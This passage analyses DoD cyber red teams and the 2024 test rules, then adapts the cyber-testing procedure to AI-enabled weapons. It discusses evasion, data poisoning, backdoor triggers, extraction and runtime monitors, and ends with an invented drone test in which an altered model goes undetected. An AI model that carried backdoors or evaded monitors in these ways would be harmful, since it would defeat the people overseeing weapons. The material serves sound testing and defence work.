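Officials have usually described the problem as a lack of resources. *Tackling DoD Cyber Red Team Deficiencies Through Systems Engineering* (2017), a paper published by the SANS Institute, a security training company, argues instead that DoD created its red teams without a structured process for defining what it needed, and that funding the existing arrangement was becoming "a huge money pit". The paper recommends designing the red teams as one system, the way engineers would design a weapon.

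The auditors' open recommendations support that argument, since a department that doesn't know how many teams it needs cannot tell whether it is spending enough. But better planning would not have stopped an expert from leaving for a job at twice the pay. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since DoD needs to decide what it is buying and will also have to pay more for it.

AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, Section 1507*, an unofficial copy of the law, shows that Congress gave two tasks to four officials, including the operational test director and the head of US Cyber Command. They had 90 days to find out what had happened to recommendations from an earlier assessment, which Congress had required in the fiscal 2020 act. They had 180 days to produce a plan for enough red teams to meet current and future demand. The plan had to state the funding, people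 and access to information that the teams needed, and include updated standards for training and staffing. The Secretary of Defense had a year to issue rules for carrying out the plan.

In May 2024 DoD's chief information officer issued a policy on the scope and authority of cyber red teams (Edwards, 2024, *Pentagon Defines Scope, Authorities of Cyber Red Teams*), but the staffing shortage continued. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, part of DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report, said that demand for adversarial cyber testing was increasing, so the office wanted more trained testers and fully staffed teams. DOT&E also planned to study the effect of recent cuts to the test workforce.

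Persistent operations reached six of the eleven combatant commands in fiscal 2021 and seven in fiscal 2023, when DOT&E hoped eventually to offer one to every command each year. In fiscal 2025 it counted six long red team campaigns. One campaign can cover more than one command, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they show no sign of rapid growth. Section 1507 requires the director to report on the teams' shortfalls every year until 2031, so Congress should at least be able to follow the trend.

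### Imitating an enemy who keeps changing

Before a red team can imitate a technique as part of a validated threat, intelligence agencies must notice it, describe it, approve the description and pass it to people with the right clearance. The team then has to learn or build the technique. This process can more or less keep up with new missiles, which take years to develop, but an enemy who finds a new software flaw can use it the same day.

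Testers working from an approved description of past attacks would not have imitated the techniques used in the SolarWinds attack, which became public in December 2020, because nobody had yet reported them. According to DOT&E, the attackers used new techniques to enter commercial networks and erased the signs of their presence, which gave them months inside.

Secrecy also limits the tests. In fiscal 2023 DOT&E wrote that assessment teams could not fully imitate advanced adversaries because intelligence about them was so highly classified. The intelligence agencies' concern is reasonable, since using an enemy's technique in a large exercise may reveal that the US knows about it. As a result, troops may never practice against the attacks DoD considers most dangerous.

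In fiscal 2021, DOT&E compared what intelligence agencies reported about advanced attackers with what its red teams could do. The most frequent gaps were too little time on the network, a limited set of tools, weak tactics, unrealistic rules for the teams, and no coherent plan for a campaign from beginning to end. Only the tools and tactics depend mainly on the red teams' skill, and DoD itself sets the time and the rules.

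A red team's tools also affect how well a test measures defenders. Antivirus software recognizes programs by their signatures, the patterns that identify known malicious code, so a red team that uses the same programs for years becomes easy to recognize. Defenders may then detect the team quickly without being any better at catching a real intruder. DOT&E supported the development of a tool that changes these signatures.

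In fiscal 2018, DOT&E estimated that defenses were improving, but that the improvement was "not outpacing the growing capabilities of potential adversaries" (quoted in Edwards 2019, *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture*).

In the fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E named four areas in which cyber test teams needed more expertise: cloud systems, networks that use unusual protocols, systems that exchange important data by radio, and AI-based attack and defense. Unusual protocols and radio were already on Gilmore's 2016 list.

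AI-based attacks are the newest threat. In April and May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published measurements of AI models completing simulated network attacks. Its May report, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, found that capability was rising quickly. A simulated network is easier to attack than a defended military one, so these results do not mean that a model could match a certified red team against a weapon. They do suggest that attackers need less and less expertise, and that a threat description based on what an unskilled group could do two years ago may now be too mild.

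DOT&E has tried to close some of these gaps with its advanced cyber operations team, which brings in specialists from national laboratories, universities, industry and the red teams. They have helped test the F-35 fighter, industrial control systems and aircraft transponders. Demand for this team has also kept growing, and the team competes for the same small group of people.

### What a test without a break-in proves

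Testers have a standard way to interpret a record without failures. Suppose they start the command post's generator 300 times, in conditions chosen at random from those it will meet in service, and it starts every time. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the starts are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If a generator fails 1 percent of the time, its chance of completing 300 trials without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. The chance is even lower at higher failure rates, so testers who see no failures can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

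If a red team instead tries 300 times to break into the post and fails every time, the same formula gives the same 1 percent, but here the result is almost useless.

If there were 10,000 ways to attack the post and only one worked, a team that tried 300 of them at random would have a 97 percent chance of missing it. The team could then report, correctly, that fewer than 1 percent of attacks succeed. But an enemy who found the working attack would use it, and succeed, every time. The generator runs into the conditions that make it fail only by chance, while an attacker spends almost all his effort looking for the conditions that make the post fail.

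The 300 attempts are not independent either. If nobody on the team understands the data link between the radar and the post, none of the 300 attempts will make good use of it, and neither would another 3,000. It makes more sense to count the team as a single trial. If that team doesn't break in, the formula gives an upper limit of 95 percent, so the result is compatible with as many as 95 percent of similar teams getting in. Three independent teams with no break-in would reduce the limit to 63 percent. To reduce it to 1 percent, DoD would need about 300 teams for this one weapon.

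Even that would describe only similar teams with the same time and rules. A foreign intelligence service, by contrast, can examine many American weapons and attack the one in which it has already found a flaw, so the weapon it chooses is likely to be weaker than a typical one.

If testers chose attack routes at random from the map that analysts draw during development, they could calculate a valid statistical bound, but it would cover only the routes on the map. The dangerous routes include ones the analysts did not think of.

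Statistics remains useful for other parts of the test. In its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E still advocated designed experiments, in which testers vary conditions systematically to learn as much as possible from a few trials. In the command post, testers can use these experiments to estimate precisely how many engagements are lost to a known attack, but not how likely somebody is to find an attack.

If a red team of known skill and access fails to break into a system in a known time, a successful attack probably requires more skill, access or time than the team had. If an equally good team had broken into the previous version in two days, there is some reason to think the new one is more secure. An evaluator who wants to use this evidence has to report the team's skill, access and time. Without those details, "no vulnerabilities exploited" could describe either a very secure system or a team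 that had only 41 hours to test it.

### Software that changes after the test

An adversarial assessment covers the software installed during the test. Test agencies have 60 days to deliver their data, and a program that updates its software every two weeks will have released four more versions by then. The results still apply to whatever has not changed, but each update can add new flaws or reopen an old one.

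In fiscal 2024, DOT&E often approved test plans only on condition that the program used the latest software and planned regression tests, which repeat earlier tests after a repair to check that the repair works and has not broken something else. Regression tests cost less than a red team, and programs can automate many of them. But they check for known flaws, so they cannot replace an attacker who examines the new code.

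Updates to US Cyber Command's Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture come faster than the tests. Its components are on separate schedules and use Agile development, in which programmers release small changes frequently. In its fiscal 2025 chapter on the program, *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)*, DOT&E reported that the services' test agencies could not keep up with the constantly changing demands, and that the services continued to field capabilities without sufficient testing. Nobody ran an operational test of the whole architecture in fiscal 2024 or 2025. The components received limited testing, mostly of cyber resilience, so the gap was larger for the other things an operational test should cover.

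DOT&E has asked Cyber Command for a regular schedule of operational tests, starting in fiscal 2026. In a 2024 report, the Defense Science Board recommended a similar change throughout DoD, with continuous testing and continuous assessment of what adversaries can do. The board noted that people learn a great deal about a system's performance after formal testing ends.

In its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E said it planned to collect data throughout a program's life, including from contractor tests, the security authorization process, maintenance and troops' first use of early versions. It also planned to work with companies to build diagnostics into software so that problems show up early.

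Data from service would include the current software, the real network and ordinary operators, all of which a test can only approximate. It is probably better evidence of reliability than any test, since thousands of hours of use will reveal how often a system crashes. It is less informative about attacks, because a capable enemy would have good reason to save his best attack for a war, when it would do the most damage and the defenders would have the least time to study it. A year without a detected intrusion could mean that the defenses held, that nobody tried, or that an intruder got in unnoticed. Testers will still have to send their own attackers against fielded systems to learn how those systems respond.

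### Limits that money would remove, and limits that would remain

With money, permission or better organization, DoD could remove many of the limits that kept the tests shallow. The table separates these from the limits that would remain even in a well-funded program.

| Limit | What DoD could change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Short tests | Pay for longer campaigns | An enemy can spend longer still |
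| Networks off limits | Write and enforce contracts that allow attacks; build good copies | Some live systems are too dangerous to attack |
| Too few red teams | Raise pay, set standards, train more people | Any team has limited knowledge |
| Outdated threats | Share intelligence sooner and update descriptions often | Nobody can describe a technique that no one has seen |
| Tests without a break-in | Send several different teams and record their effort | The result gives no failure rate |
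| Changing software | Automate repeat tests and attack new versions regularly | New code can contain new flaws |

In fiscal 2024 DOT&E checked whether 134 programs with approved test plans could pay for their remaining tests. More than half could, but 21 had shortfalls, mainly in instruments for flight tests, live fire tests and realistic threats. The services provide the attackers for cyber tests as a shared resource, so a program can have the money for its assessment and still not get an expert team. No single program office has much reason to pay for training people who will spend most of their time testing other offices' weapons.

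Programs in the middle tier of acquisition, a route Congress created for rapid prototyping and fielding, are in a worse position. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E reviewed 45 test strategies from these programs and declined to certify eight, mainly because there were too few resources to test the system in realistic conditions, including under cyber attack. Another 52 programs had not yet finished a strategy or had not made one available to DOT&E.

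The limits in the table's last column are a good reason to put more of the effort into testing what happens after a break-in. In fiscal 2023, most of the commands DOT&E assessed had effective defenses at the edge of their networks, but red teams that got past them were generally successful. DOT&E considered it highly likely that a persistent enemy would get past any such defense, given enough time. Testers who give the red team credentials at the start, as Gilmore suggested in 2016, don't need to estimate how long the break-in would take.

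Defenders can also limit the harm an intruder does once inside. In fiscal 2021, DOT&E concluded from exercises and tests that red teams had difficulty disrupting missions where well-trained people actively defended networks built on "zero trust" ideas. Such networks keep checking users and devices instead of trusting whatever is already inside. But the red teams chose which harm to attempt, and a more imaginative enemy might attempt one they had not considered.

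## Cyber and AI enter one test rulebook, 2024 to 2026

For ten years the operational test director set the rules for cyber tests in memos to the heads of the test agencies, and some program offices dismissed them as recommendations. On 9 December 2024 DoD moved the rules into its permanent regulations. Douglas Schmidt, then the director, approved a general instruction and a set of manuals with detailed procedures. One manual covers survivability, including cyber attack, and another covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Cyber and AI testing therefore got rules of the same rank on the same day, although the testers had far more experience with cyber testing.

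### One instruction for operational and live fire tests

The general document, Instruction 5000.98, replaced Instruction 5000.89 as the policy for operational testing, while 5000.89 remained the policy for developmental testing. The Air Force had merged 5000.89 with its own test rules, so it had to tell its testers which parts no longer applied. It did so within three months, in an administrative change to the Department of the Air Force's *Capabilities-Based Test and Evaluation* (2025).

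The new instruction covers operational testing and live fire testing together. Live fire testing traditionally meant shooting real munitions at a vehicle, ship or aircraft to see the effects on it and its crew. The Department of Defense now also counts cyber attacks and jamming as live threats, and requires live fire testing of any critical system that can "degrade, disable, deceive, or destroy forces or missions". The specialists who test a ship's network by attacking it belong to the same working group as those who study torpedo damage to its hull.

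For programs on the oversight list, the director must approve the plans and resources for both operational and live fire tests. If testers lose required data or fail to collect it, the test is incomplete unless the director waives the requirement. A test leader needs the director's agreement to change an approved event, but may make the change and report it afterwards if they cannot reach a representative in time.

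The instruction also encourages integrated testing, in which one event provides data for both developmental and operational testers. Test agencies can also use results from military exercises and from contractors' tests, which can supply much of the evidence. The agencies must first set up a scoring process to decide which data are good enough, and must check whether later hardware or software changes have affected data they already accepted. The initial operational test must then cover whatever is still missing.

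Systems that change quickly, such as those built around software or AI, need more frequent follow-on tests. A new threat is also a reason to retest a system that hasn't changed, which partly closes the gap in the developmental cyber policy for such systems. Program managers must agree with testers on what will trigger a new evaluation, such as the passage of time or a change of mission.

The instruction refers anyone testing an AI-enabled system to Manual 5000.97, but DoD published the AI manual as 5000.101. The number probably changed late in drafting.

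### Cyber becomes one threat among several

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.99* (2024) cancelled Behler's 2018 memo on cyber testing, along with three others on testing financial systems for fraud, on cloud computing and on electromagnetic interference. Cyber is now one of several categories of threat. Another category covers threats that don't fit elsewhere, including attacks that use AI.

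The core of Gilmore's 2014 procedure remains in place: a cooperative test, an adversarial test against a validated threat, and a measure of the effect on the mission. The three attributes that replaced Gilmore's four functions now match the terms that survivability testers use for every weapon. Preventing an attack reduces susceptibility, mitigating it reduces vulnerability, and recovering from it is recoverability.

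Common terms let testers combine threats. They could jam the invented command post's radar link while the red team attacks its display, and report one mission effect for both. An enemy would have good reason to combine the attacks too, and separate tests could miss the combined effect if the crew's backup for a failed display depended on the radio that the enemy was jamming.

The manual changes several details of the cyber tests:

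- Testers repeat the cooperative tests for each acquisition decision, while the number of adversarial tests depends on the route by which DoD is buying the system.
- Before each decision, the test team also updates a risk assessment that traces possible attacks to the functions the mission cannot do without.
- The attackers log every action, including failures, with the time they spent at the keyboard, their level of access and the tools they used.
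- Testers compare the defenders' detections with the attackers' log to separate real detections from false alarms.
- They record any harm to operations that the defenders caused themselves, for example by shutting down a server the crew needed.

The log of failed attempts is a considerable improvement because a team that does not break in now has to leave a record of how hard it tried. Counting false alarms also matters. A detector that reports everything will catch every attack but may still be useless, because operators may ignore it, as operators in the 2018 GAO study ignored a warning that was always red.

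Testers also have to try each starting position that applies to the system, rather than just record where an attack began. The 2024 list covers attackers with neither physical access nor a login, attackers with both, and attackers with a login but no physical access. It omits attackers who can reach the equipment but have no login, as was true of many of the "near-siders" in the GAO study. A team that only follows the list will miss this position, though a good team will probably try it anyway.

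In the manual, the Department of Defense wants testers to find the conditions under which a system can operate "at a stated likelihood of success". This aim suits jamming better than cyber attack. Testers can raise a jammer's power until the radio link fails, then report that the link works nine times in ten up to a certain power. A cyber attack has no similar quantity for them to increase.

This manual covers AI as both a target and a means of attack. It gives AI applications as an example of where an enemy might interfere with a system, and testers must consider whether someone could corrupt the data behind those applications.

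### The manual for AI

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples that people have labeled. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, or to generative AI, which includes the large language models behind chatbots. DoD planned to add these when test procedures for them matured. A weapon that contains a language model must still meet the general instruction and the survivability manual, but its testers have no AI procedure written for it. Manual 5000.101 does tell test planners to account for hallucinations, meaning false or nonsensical generated content, although these are chiefly a problem of the systems it excludes.

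Most of the manual's new material concerns data. Testers and developers must distinguish four data sets. For the truck classifier described earlier, developers train the model on the first set of pictures and adjust its settings using a second set drawn from the same population. Developers and testers share a third set so that both measure the finished model the same way. The testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, to themselves. It may not contain any picture from the other sets, and it should include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs, such as trucks under snow or a picture from a damaged camera.

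Withholding the fourth set serves much the same purpose as keeping the contractor off the red team. Both prevent the people who built the system from preparing it for the particular test it will face. The manual uses "test datasets" both for pictures that developers share and for pictures that testers must withhold, so anyone copying the phrase into a contract needs to state which kind is meant.

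The testers, however, need to see the developers' data to confirm that their pictures are new to the model. Program managers must give them access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and test organizations help write the contracts that secure this access. The manual also requires each program to appoint a trusted agent, who helps the testers build and maintain their datasets. GAO found in 2021 that cyber requirements were often missing from contracts. Under the AI manual, data access at least comes to contract writers' attention early.

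Tests of the whole system are required, but many tests of the model alone are optional. The required tests cover how the model works with other equipment and its operators, and what happens when it makes a mistake. Test agencies must also evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do and whether they notice when it behaves unexpectedly. This continues the 2014 emphasis on the mission, because a classifier that reliably finds trucks contributes little to the mission if its operators no longer trust it.

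The model's own scores still matter, and the manual names accuracy, precision and recall as examples. If the classifier marks 100 objects as trucks and 90 of them are trucks, its precision is 90 percent. If the pictures contain 120 trucks, it found 75 percent of them, which is its recall. A commander about to fire at the marked objects will care most about precision, while one who fears an ambush will care more about recall, so test planners have to add measures that suit the mission.

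Live fire testers must also attack the AI, and their attacks must include data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), evasion (deceiving the finished model), interrogation and extraction. The manual's glossary defines the first two clearly enough to plan a test around, but testers will have to look elsewhere for usable definitions of the other two. It defines interrogation as putting questions to an AI system to get information from it, which describes most ordinary use. It defines extraction as "retrieving specific information or features from data using AI techniques", which describes analysts' everyday work with AI and leaves out attempts to copy a model or recover its training data.

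The manual also extends testing beyond the purchase. Programs need a plan for monitoring the system in service and detecting when its input data begin to differ from earlier data. Test organizations support ways to alert the operators, disengage the system or restore an earlier version if its performance becomes a problem.

### The two manuals compared

An AI-enabled system has to be tested under both manuals, because the AI manual applies the survivability manual's procedures to it. The table compares what each manual adds.

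| Question | Cyber attack (5000.99) | AI (5000.101) |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Operational and live fire testers, with a red team that meets DoD's red team rules and has NSA certification for work on DoD networks | The same testers, with AI experts on the planning team and a trusted agent for test data |
| Against what threat? | The validated enemy actions that are most likely and most dangerous | Poisoning, evasion, interrogation and extraction, plus unfamiliar and faulty inputs |
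| With what minimum data? | A fixed list covering each attack, its detection, its mission effect and the recovery | Example metrics and required descriptions of the model and its datasets, but no fixed list of results |
| When? | From early components into service, with cooperative tests repeated for each acquisition decision | At the pace of the model's development and then in service |
| What makes a test inadequate? | Missing required data, or unapproved departures from the plan | The same, plus failure to meet criteria that the test agency defines |

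The first row shows a gap in skills. NSA certification establishes that a red team can safely imitate an intruder on a network. The AI manual has no equivalent for testers who attack models, although planting false training pictures takes different skills from stealing a password.

The third and fifth rows matter more for the results. Because the cyber list is fixed, an evaluator should be able to compare reports from two test agencies. An AI test agency chooses its own measures and decides how much evidence is enough. A test is still incomplete without its required data, but for AI the agency's own plan sets most of those requirements. If the plan requires little data, testers can complete the test easily.

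### Deciding how much AI testing is enough

The AI manual suggests two ways for testers to define adequacy. They can measure how different the test data are from the training data, or check whether the test data contain the same combinations of conditions as the real environment.

Suppose testers of the truck classifier care about three conditions, each with two values: bare ground or snow, day or night, and trucks in the open or under netting. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. A test agency with little time might collect pictures of only these four:

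- bare ground, day, open;
- bare ground, night, netting;
- snow, day, netting;
- snow, night, open.

The list efficiently covers every pair of values, so the agency will see any failure that depends on one condition or on two together, such as netting on snow. But it includes no picture of a netted truck on snow at night, so if the classifier fails only when all three conditions are present, the agency will miss the failure, however many thousands of pictures it takes of the other combinations.

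A second agency might insist on all eight. Both would have followed the manual and could report that their tests were adequate. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten conditions with two values each produce 1,024 combinations and twenty produce more than a million. How many combinations testers cover should depend on how much harm an undetected failure would do.

Leaving the criteria open was reasonable in 2024, because no single threshold would have suited both a truck classifier and a system for predicting engine failures. Gilmore had also left room for judgment on cyber tests, but he required a common set of data. AI testing similarly needs someone to compare the agencies' choices and object to the weak ones. For programs on the oversight list, that is the operational test director's job.

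### Guidebooks for AI, a manual for cyber

The December 2024 rules cover operational and live fire tests, and DoD issued guidebooks for the developmental tests that come earlier. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) came out in February, and a companion volume on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) followed in September. The main difficulties listed in the companion volume include problems with data and AI components whose inner workings testers cannot inspect.

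Cyber testing began the same way, with a 2015 guidebook that some program offices treated as optional. Standard (2025) reported in the summer of 2025 that a binding manual had passed its legal review. The Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), the first manual specifically for developmental cyber testing, took effect on 25 February 2026, more than ten years after the guidebook. It appears to be the manual that the department's policy page still cited under a temporary number in May.

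AI programs may make the same excuse if the guidance on their developmental tests is only advisory. The excuse would be harder to make than it was for cyber programs in 2015, because program offices now know that operational testers will eventually demand the training data and attack the model. Developmental tests still matter, because a model, like a weapon, is easier to fix before the operational test.

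### A smaller office and faster purchases

The AI manual had been in force for less than six months when Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, reorganized the director's office. In a May 2025 memo, he limited it to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He wrote that a review had found redundant and nonessential work that the law did not require, and that he expected the reorganization to save more than $300 million a year.

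Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programs. The department defended it by saying that the services would keep running operational tests and the smaller office would keep overseeing them. That is true of the tests themselves, which the director's staff never ran, but it is less reassuring about comparisons between agencies. Only an office above the services can make those comparisons, and the AI manual depends on them more than the cyber manual does.

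The oversight list had 173 programs in September 2025, nearly four for each person in the reorganized office, including its leader. The office still has to approve the programs' test plans. Some of its staff already work outside their expertise, and they must now also judge datasets and models. An official without a background in machine learning could miss the flaws in the four-combination plan for the truck classifier.

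In November 2025 Hegseth also announced an overhaul of how the department buys weapons, mainly to deliver them faster. The reform called for more integrated testing, which was already in Instruction 5000.98 and which testers had wanted for years. Test agencies guard against unreliable data through a scoring process that lets them reject data they cannot trust. An agency under pressure to help field a system quickly will find it harder to reject the contractor's data, especially if the director's staff have less time to support it.

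In the fiscal 2026 authorization act, which became law in December 2025, Congress told the department to form a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. The Senate also made a request about testing the survivability of AI, and the director lists that request as complete. Gilmore's list set minimum data for operational tests of cybersecurity. The AI manual has no equivalent, but the common framework could provide one.

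The official copies of the Department of Defense instruction and the survivability and AI manuals show no change since 9 December 2024, so the AI manual still excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning.

DoD took a little over ten years to get from Gilmore's memo to a cyber manual, or about twenty-five if the count starts with DOT&E's first information assurance policy in 1999. It wasted much of that time, but the rules improved because people were using them. Gilmore based his 2016 changes, for example, on what the tests had shown. DoD issued its AI manual before it had a comparable history of AI tests. Programs benefit because they know early what testers will ask for. But the manual's gaps will also have to be corrected through use, and the office that has to collect that experience and write the revisions lost about half its staff in the manual's first year.

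## Testing AI against an adversary with the cyber procedure

Since December 2024, live fire testers have had to attack the AI in AI-enabled weapons, but DoD largely left them to work out how. They already have a procedure for attacking computers, improved over ten years of use, and much of it also works on AI. The parts that need changing mostly depend on an attack leaving traces on a network, or on engineers being able to repair any flaw the attackers find.

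### Attacks on a model

An enemy can attack an AI model in four ways that ordinary software doesn't allow:

- Deceptive inputs, which DoD calls evasion, make a finished model give a wrong answer.
- Corrupted training data, or poisoning, teaches the model something false.
- A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a signal chosen by an enemy that makes a poisoned model misbehave, though it works normally the rest of the time.
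- Extraction means recovering a model, or the data that trained it, without the owner's permission.

In the best-known attack, researchers altered a stop sign so that a classifier labeled it a speed limit sign. Attacks like this one make a model's accuracy depend on the adversary.

*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the National Academies' study for the Air Force, argues that the most likely attacks on an AI component begin with an ordinary break-in, which gives the intruder access to the model, its data or its output. It also finds that researchers mostly studied attacks that need unimpeded access to the model, which the usual defenses of a deployed Air Force system should prevent.

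It qualified this finding in two ways. An attack developed on an accessible model may also work on a different one, and an enemy can use camouflage without network access. The finding also fits a model on a guarded network better than one inside a cheap drone, which an enemy can shoot down and take apart.

The committee wanted red team research on two kinds of enemy, one who relies on camouflage and one who first breaks into the system. Testers can use the cyber procedure almost unchanged for the enemy who breaks in. Testing against camouflage is closer to the older work on countermeasures, so a red team for AI may need people who understand paint and netting as well as networks.

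### Finding weaknesses that nobody can patch

The cooperative assessment suits AI well. The Department of Defense tells test organizations to seek access to a model's trained parameters, the numbers it learned from its data. A team with these parameters can find inputs that deceive the model much faster than an outsider could.

The team also has to check ordinary security, such as who can alter the training pictures or replace the model file. Gilmore tied his sixteen compliance items to NIST's security controls, and NIST is now developing overlays that apply such controls to AI systems, including their training data and model weights. A test agency could build a short AI checklist from these overlays. As with other checklists, though, a program could pass every item and still field a model that can be defeated with a coat of paint.

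Repairs are a bigger problem. After a cooperative cyber assessment, the program office changes passwords and installs patches. But many well-known weaknesses in AI have no known fix, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025). Most of the team work at Carnegie Mellon University or its Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research center that DoD funds. Researchers have studied images designed to deceive AI for more than a decade and made little progress against them.

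Adversarial training is the closest thing to a patch. Developers add deceptive examples to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. The National Academies committee found that making a model more resistant often worsens its ordinary performance, and that defenses built against known attacks do not stop new ones. Retraining also produces a new model, so testers have to repeat at least some of their earlier tests.

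Cyber testers have some experience with flaws that nobody can remove. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors. Engineers block the attacks they know about, make others harder to carry out, and add further layers of defense. The paper recommends that red teams report a general class of AI attack separately from each specific example. A report on a truck classifier could then list painted patterns as an open weakness even after retraining had defeated one pattern, and the program office could not claim to have fixed the whole class.

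The committee called it intractable to test every possible hidden trigger. It suggested that testers plant their own trigger and check whether the monitor that watches the model in service detects the failure. This is a sensible test of the monitor, but it does not show whether someone else's trigger is already in the model.

For some deceptive inputs, testers may be able to get stronger evidence than a cyber red team can offer. Certified robustness methods can prove that no change within a patch of limited size on a given picture will alter a classifier's answer. The committee reported that these methods tended to work only in restricted cases, reduce accuracy and need a lot of computing, although newer versions were improving. A proof about a small patch also would not cover larger changes, such as a net hiding a truck.

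### The attackers and the enemy they imitate

An adversarial assessment tests the whole system, and tests of military AI should do the same, because real attackers take the easiest route, whether through the model or through ordinary software. For example, an enemy who can erase a drone's markings with a stolen password doesn't need to deceive its classifier.

Poisoning is harder to fit into the assessment because the enemy would do it months or years earlier, while developers were collecting data. A red team cannot poison the real training data without damaging the weapon, so it has to use a copy. The test can then show how the poison affects the model, but not whether an enemy could have got it past the people who check the data. White cards have the same limitation in cyber tests. Someone therefore has to examine the data supply during development. *Tailorable Risk-informed AI T&E Strategy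 (TRAITES) Framework* (Lanus, 2025) sorts the risks by stage, placing poisoning at the first collection of data, and triggers and malicious model updates after deployment.

#### Certified teams

The AI manual includes no counterpart to the NSA's certification of cyber red teams. In 2021 DeHenre, an Air Force intelligence officer, proposed a central DoD red team for AI. She expected it to rely at first on researchers and contractors because the department lacked people with the skills. In a 2023 briefing by Alexander, the operational test director's office still listed new requirements for AI red teams among the things it had to define. DoD may have since arranged certification elsewhere.

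Existing certified teams may not have practiced these attacks. Sinha and colleagues drew on a review of 69 papers about cyber red teams, none of which reported a team exploiting an AI component. Published papers are an imperfect guide to secret military work, but these suggest that the teams need help with models. The simplest arrangement would be to add machine learning specialists to certified teams, which already have experience working safely on military networks.

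#### Validated threats

Without a validated threat, testers could invent an enemy with the same skills they have. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the threat model the core design choice in a red team exercise. The threat model determines which tests are fair and which results count as harm.

DoD's AI manual lists attack techniques but does not describe an enemy who uses them. DoD makes the Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security responsible for intelligence support to weapons programs and for advising the test director on that support. The survivability manual, which requires a validated threat description, also covers AI-enabled systems, so testers have grounds to ask for one. The AI manual does not show whether intelligence agencies have issued such a description for attacks on AI, and they would probably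 classify it anyway.

Meanwhile, testers can consult public catalogs of attack techniques. SEI's *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026), a slide presentation, mentions two, MITRE ATLAS and a taxonomy from NIST. These catalogs list what is possible, but only intelligence can show which techniques a particular enemy has mastered. CNAS (2025), a March report on testing from the think tank Center for a New American Security, recommended sharing adversarial threat models. Sharing them would at least keep the program office and its testers from preparing for different enemies.

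An AI threat description also needs to include what the attacker knows about the model, which a cyber description can leave out. Gilmore's difficulty grades cover an attacker's training and resources, but the result of an attack on a model also depends heavily on this knowledge. The attacker might have watched the weapon at work, built a similar model, captured a copy or gained access to the training data. A report that gives only the attacker's skill would be hard to interpret.

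### Noticing a deceived model

If an intruder replaces a model file, observers can time the detection, response and recovery as in any cyber test. But a truck painted to fool the model does not log in to anything or send data across the network, so the network defenders in the test have nothing to find. An automatic monitor or the operator has to notice the attack instead.

Monitors of this kind check a system's output against set limits and switch the system to a safer mode if the output falls outside them. This is called runtime assurance, and the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists it as a test method, along with adversarial testing. A monitor can catch an absurd output, such as a truck moving at the speed of a jet. Missed detections are harder to catch, because a classifier produces the same output for an empty road as for a road full of trucks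 it has failed to recognize.

Operators might do better. To help find out, the AI manual calls for cognitive and physiological measurements of them. This requirement is useful because the National Academies committee found that the effect of adversarial attacks on people working with AI was not well understood.

In one discouraging example from GAO, operators in a cyber test mistook a simulated attack for an ordinary crash. An operator who can still see the camera picture is better placed than they were, because the picture can be used to check the software. That check is impossible if the display shows only a list of detected vehicles. Tests should therefore use the actual display and the usual workload. An operator watching one video in a quiet room may notice a missing mark that they would overlook while watching four.

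Testers also need to split time to restore into two measurements. A unit might turn off a deceived classifier within an hour and return to its older methods, while the contractor needs weeks to retrain the model. A report needs both times to show how quickly the unit got back to work without implying that the system had been repaired by then.

Measuring mission effect needs the least adaptation, but testers should also measure how the unit performs with the AI switched off. Otherwise they cannot tell the commander whether switching it off is the right response.

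### An invented drone

This example and its numbers are invented. A small drone films a road, and its software draws a box around every vehicle it classifies as a military truck. An operator watches the video and reports the trucks to headquarters. The unit must report at least 75 percent of them.

Before any attack, 60 military trucks pass the drone. The software marks 54 and the operators report 51, or 85 percent. In a similar run with the boxes switched off, the operators report 42 of 60, or 70 percent. The AI therefore raises the share of trucks this unit reports by 15 percentage points, enough to lift it above its requirement.

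In the cooperative phase, testers examine the drone with the contractor's help and record the following:

| What the testers examine | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Access to the model file | Anyone with a shared maintenance password can replace the file, and the drone does not check it |
| Origin of the training pictures | 30 percent came from a public collection that nobody had vetted |
| Deceptive inputs | A painted pattern reduces the share of trucks marked from 90 to 15 percent in edited pictures, and to 45 percent on real trucks |
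| Response to a planted trigger | The monitor raises no alarm in ten flights |
| Extraction | The team copies the model from a "captured" drone in two hours |

The third row shows why tests should take place outside the laboratory. The pattern is much less effective on real trucks, where light and viewing angle vary, than in edited pictures. The program office changes the password but postpones the file check, and has no quick fix for the pattern.

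The adversarial phase has two parts. In the first, the approved threat is an enemy who has captured one drone but has no access to the unit's network. The red team devises its own pattern, and another 60 trucks painted with it pass from 10:00 to 11:30. The software marks 24, and the operators report 30. At 10:40 an operator sees a truck without a box and reports a camera fault. Technicians find nothing wrong with the camera, and at 11:30 they tell the crew to switch off the boxes.

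In the second part, the test staff give the red team a maintenance login. At 13:00 the team loads an altered model that ignores any truck with a blue tarpaulin. The drone works normally for an hour, and then 20 trucks with blue tarpaulins drive past. The software marks none of them, and the operators report four. By 16:00 nobody has noticed the change, and the test staff reveal it. The crew then needs 20 minutes to reload the original model.

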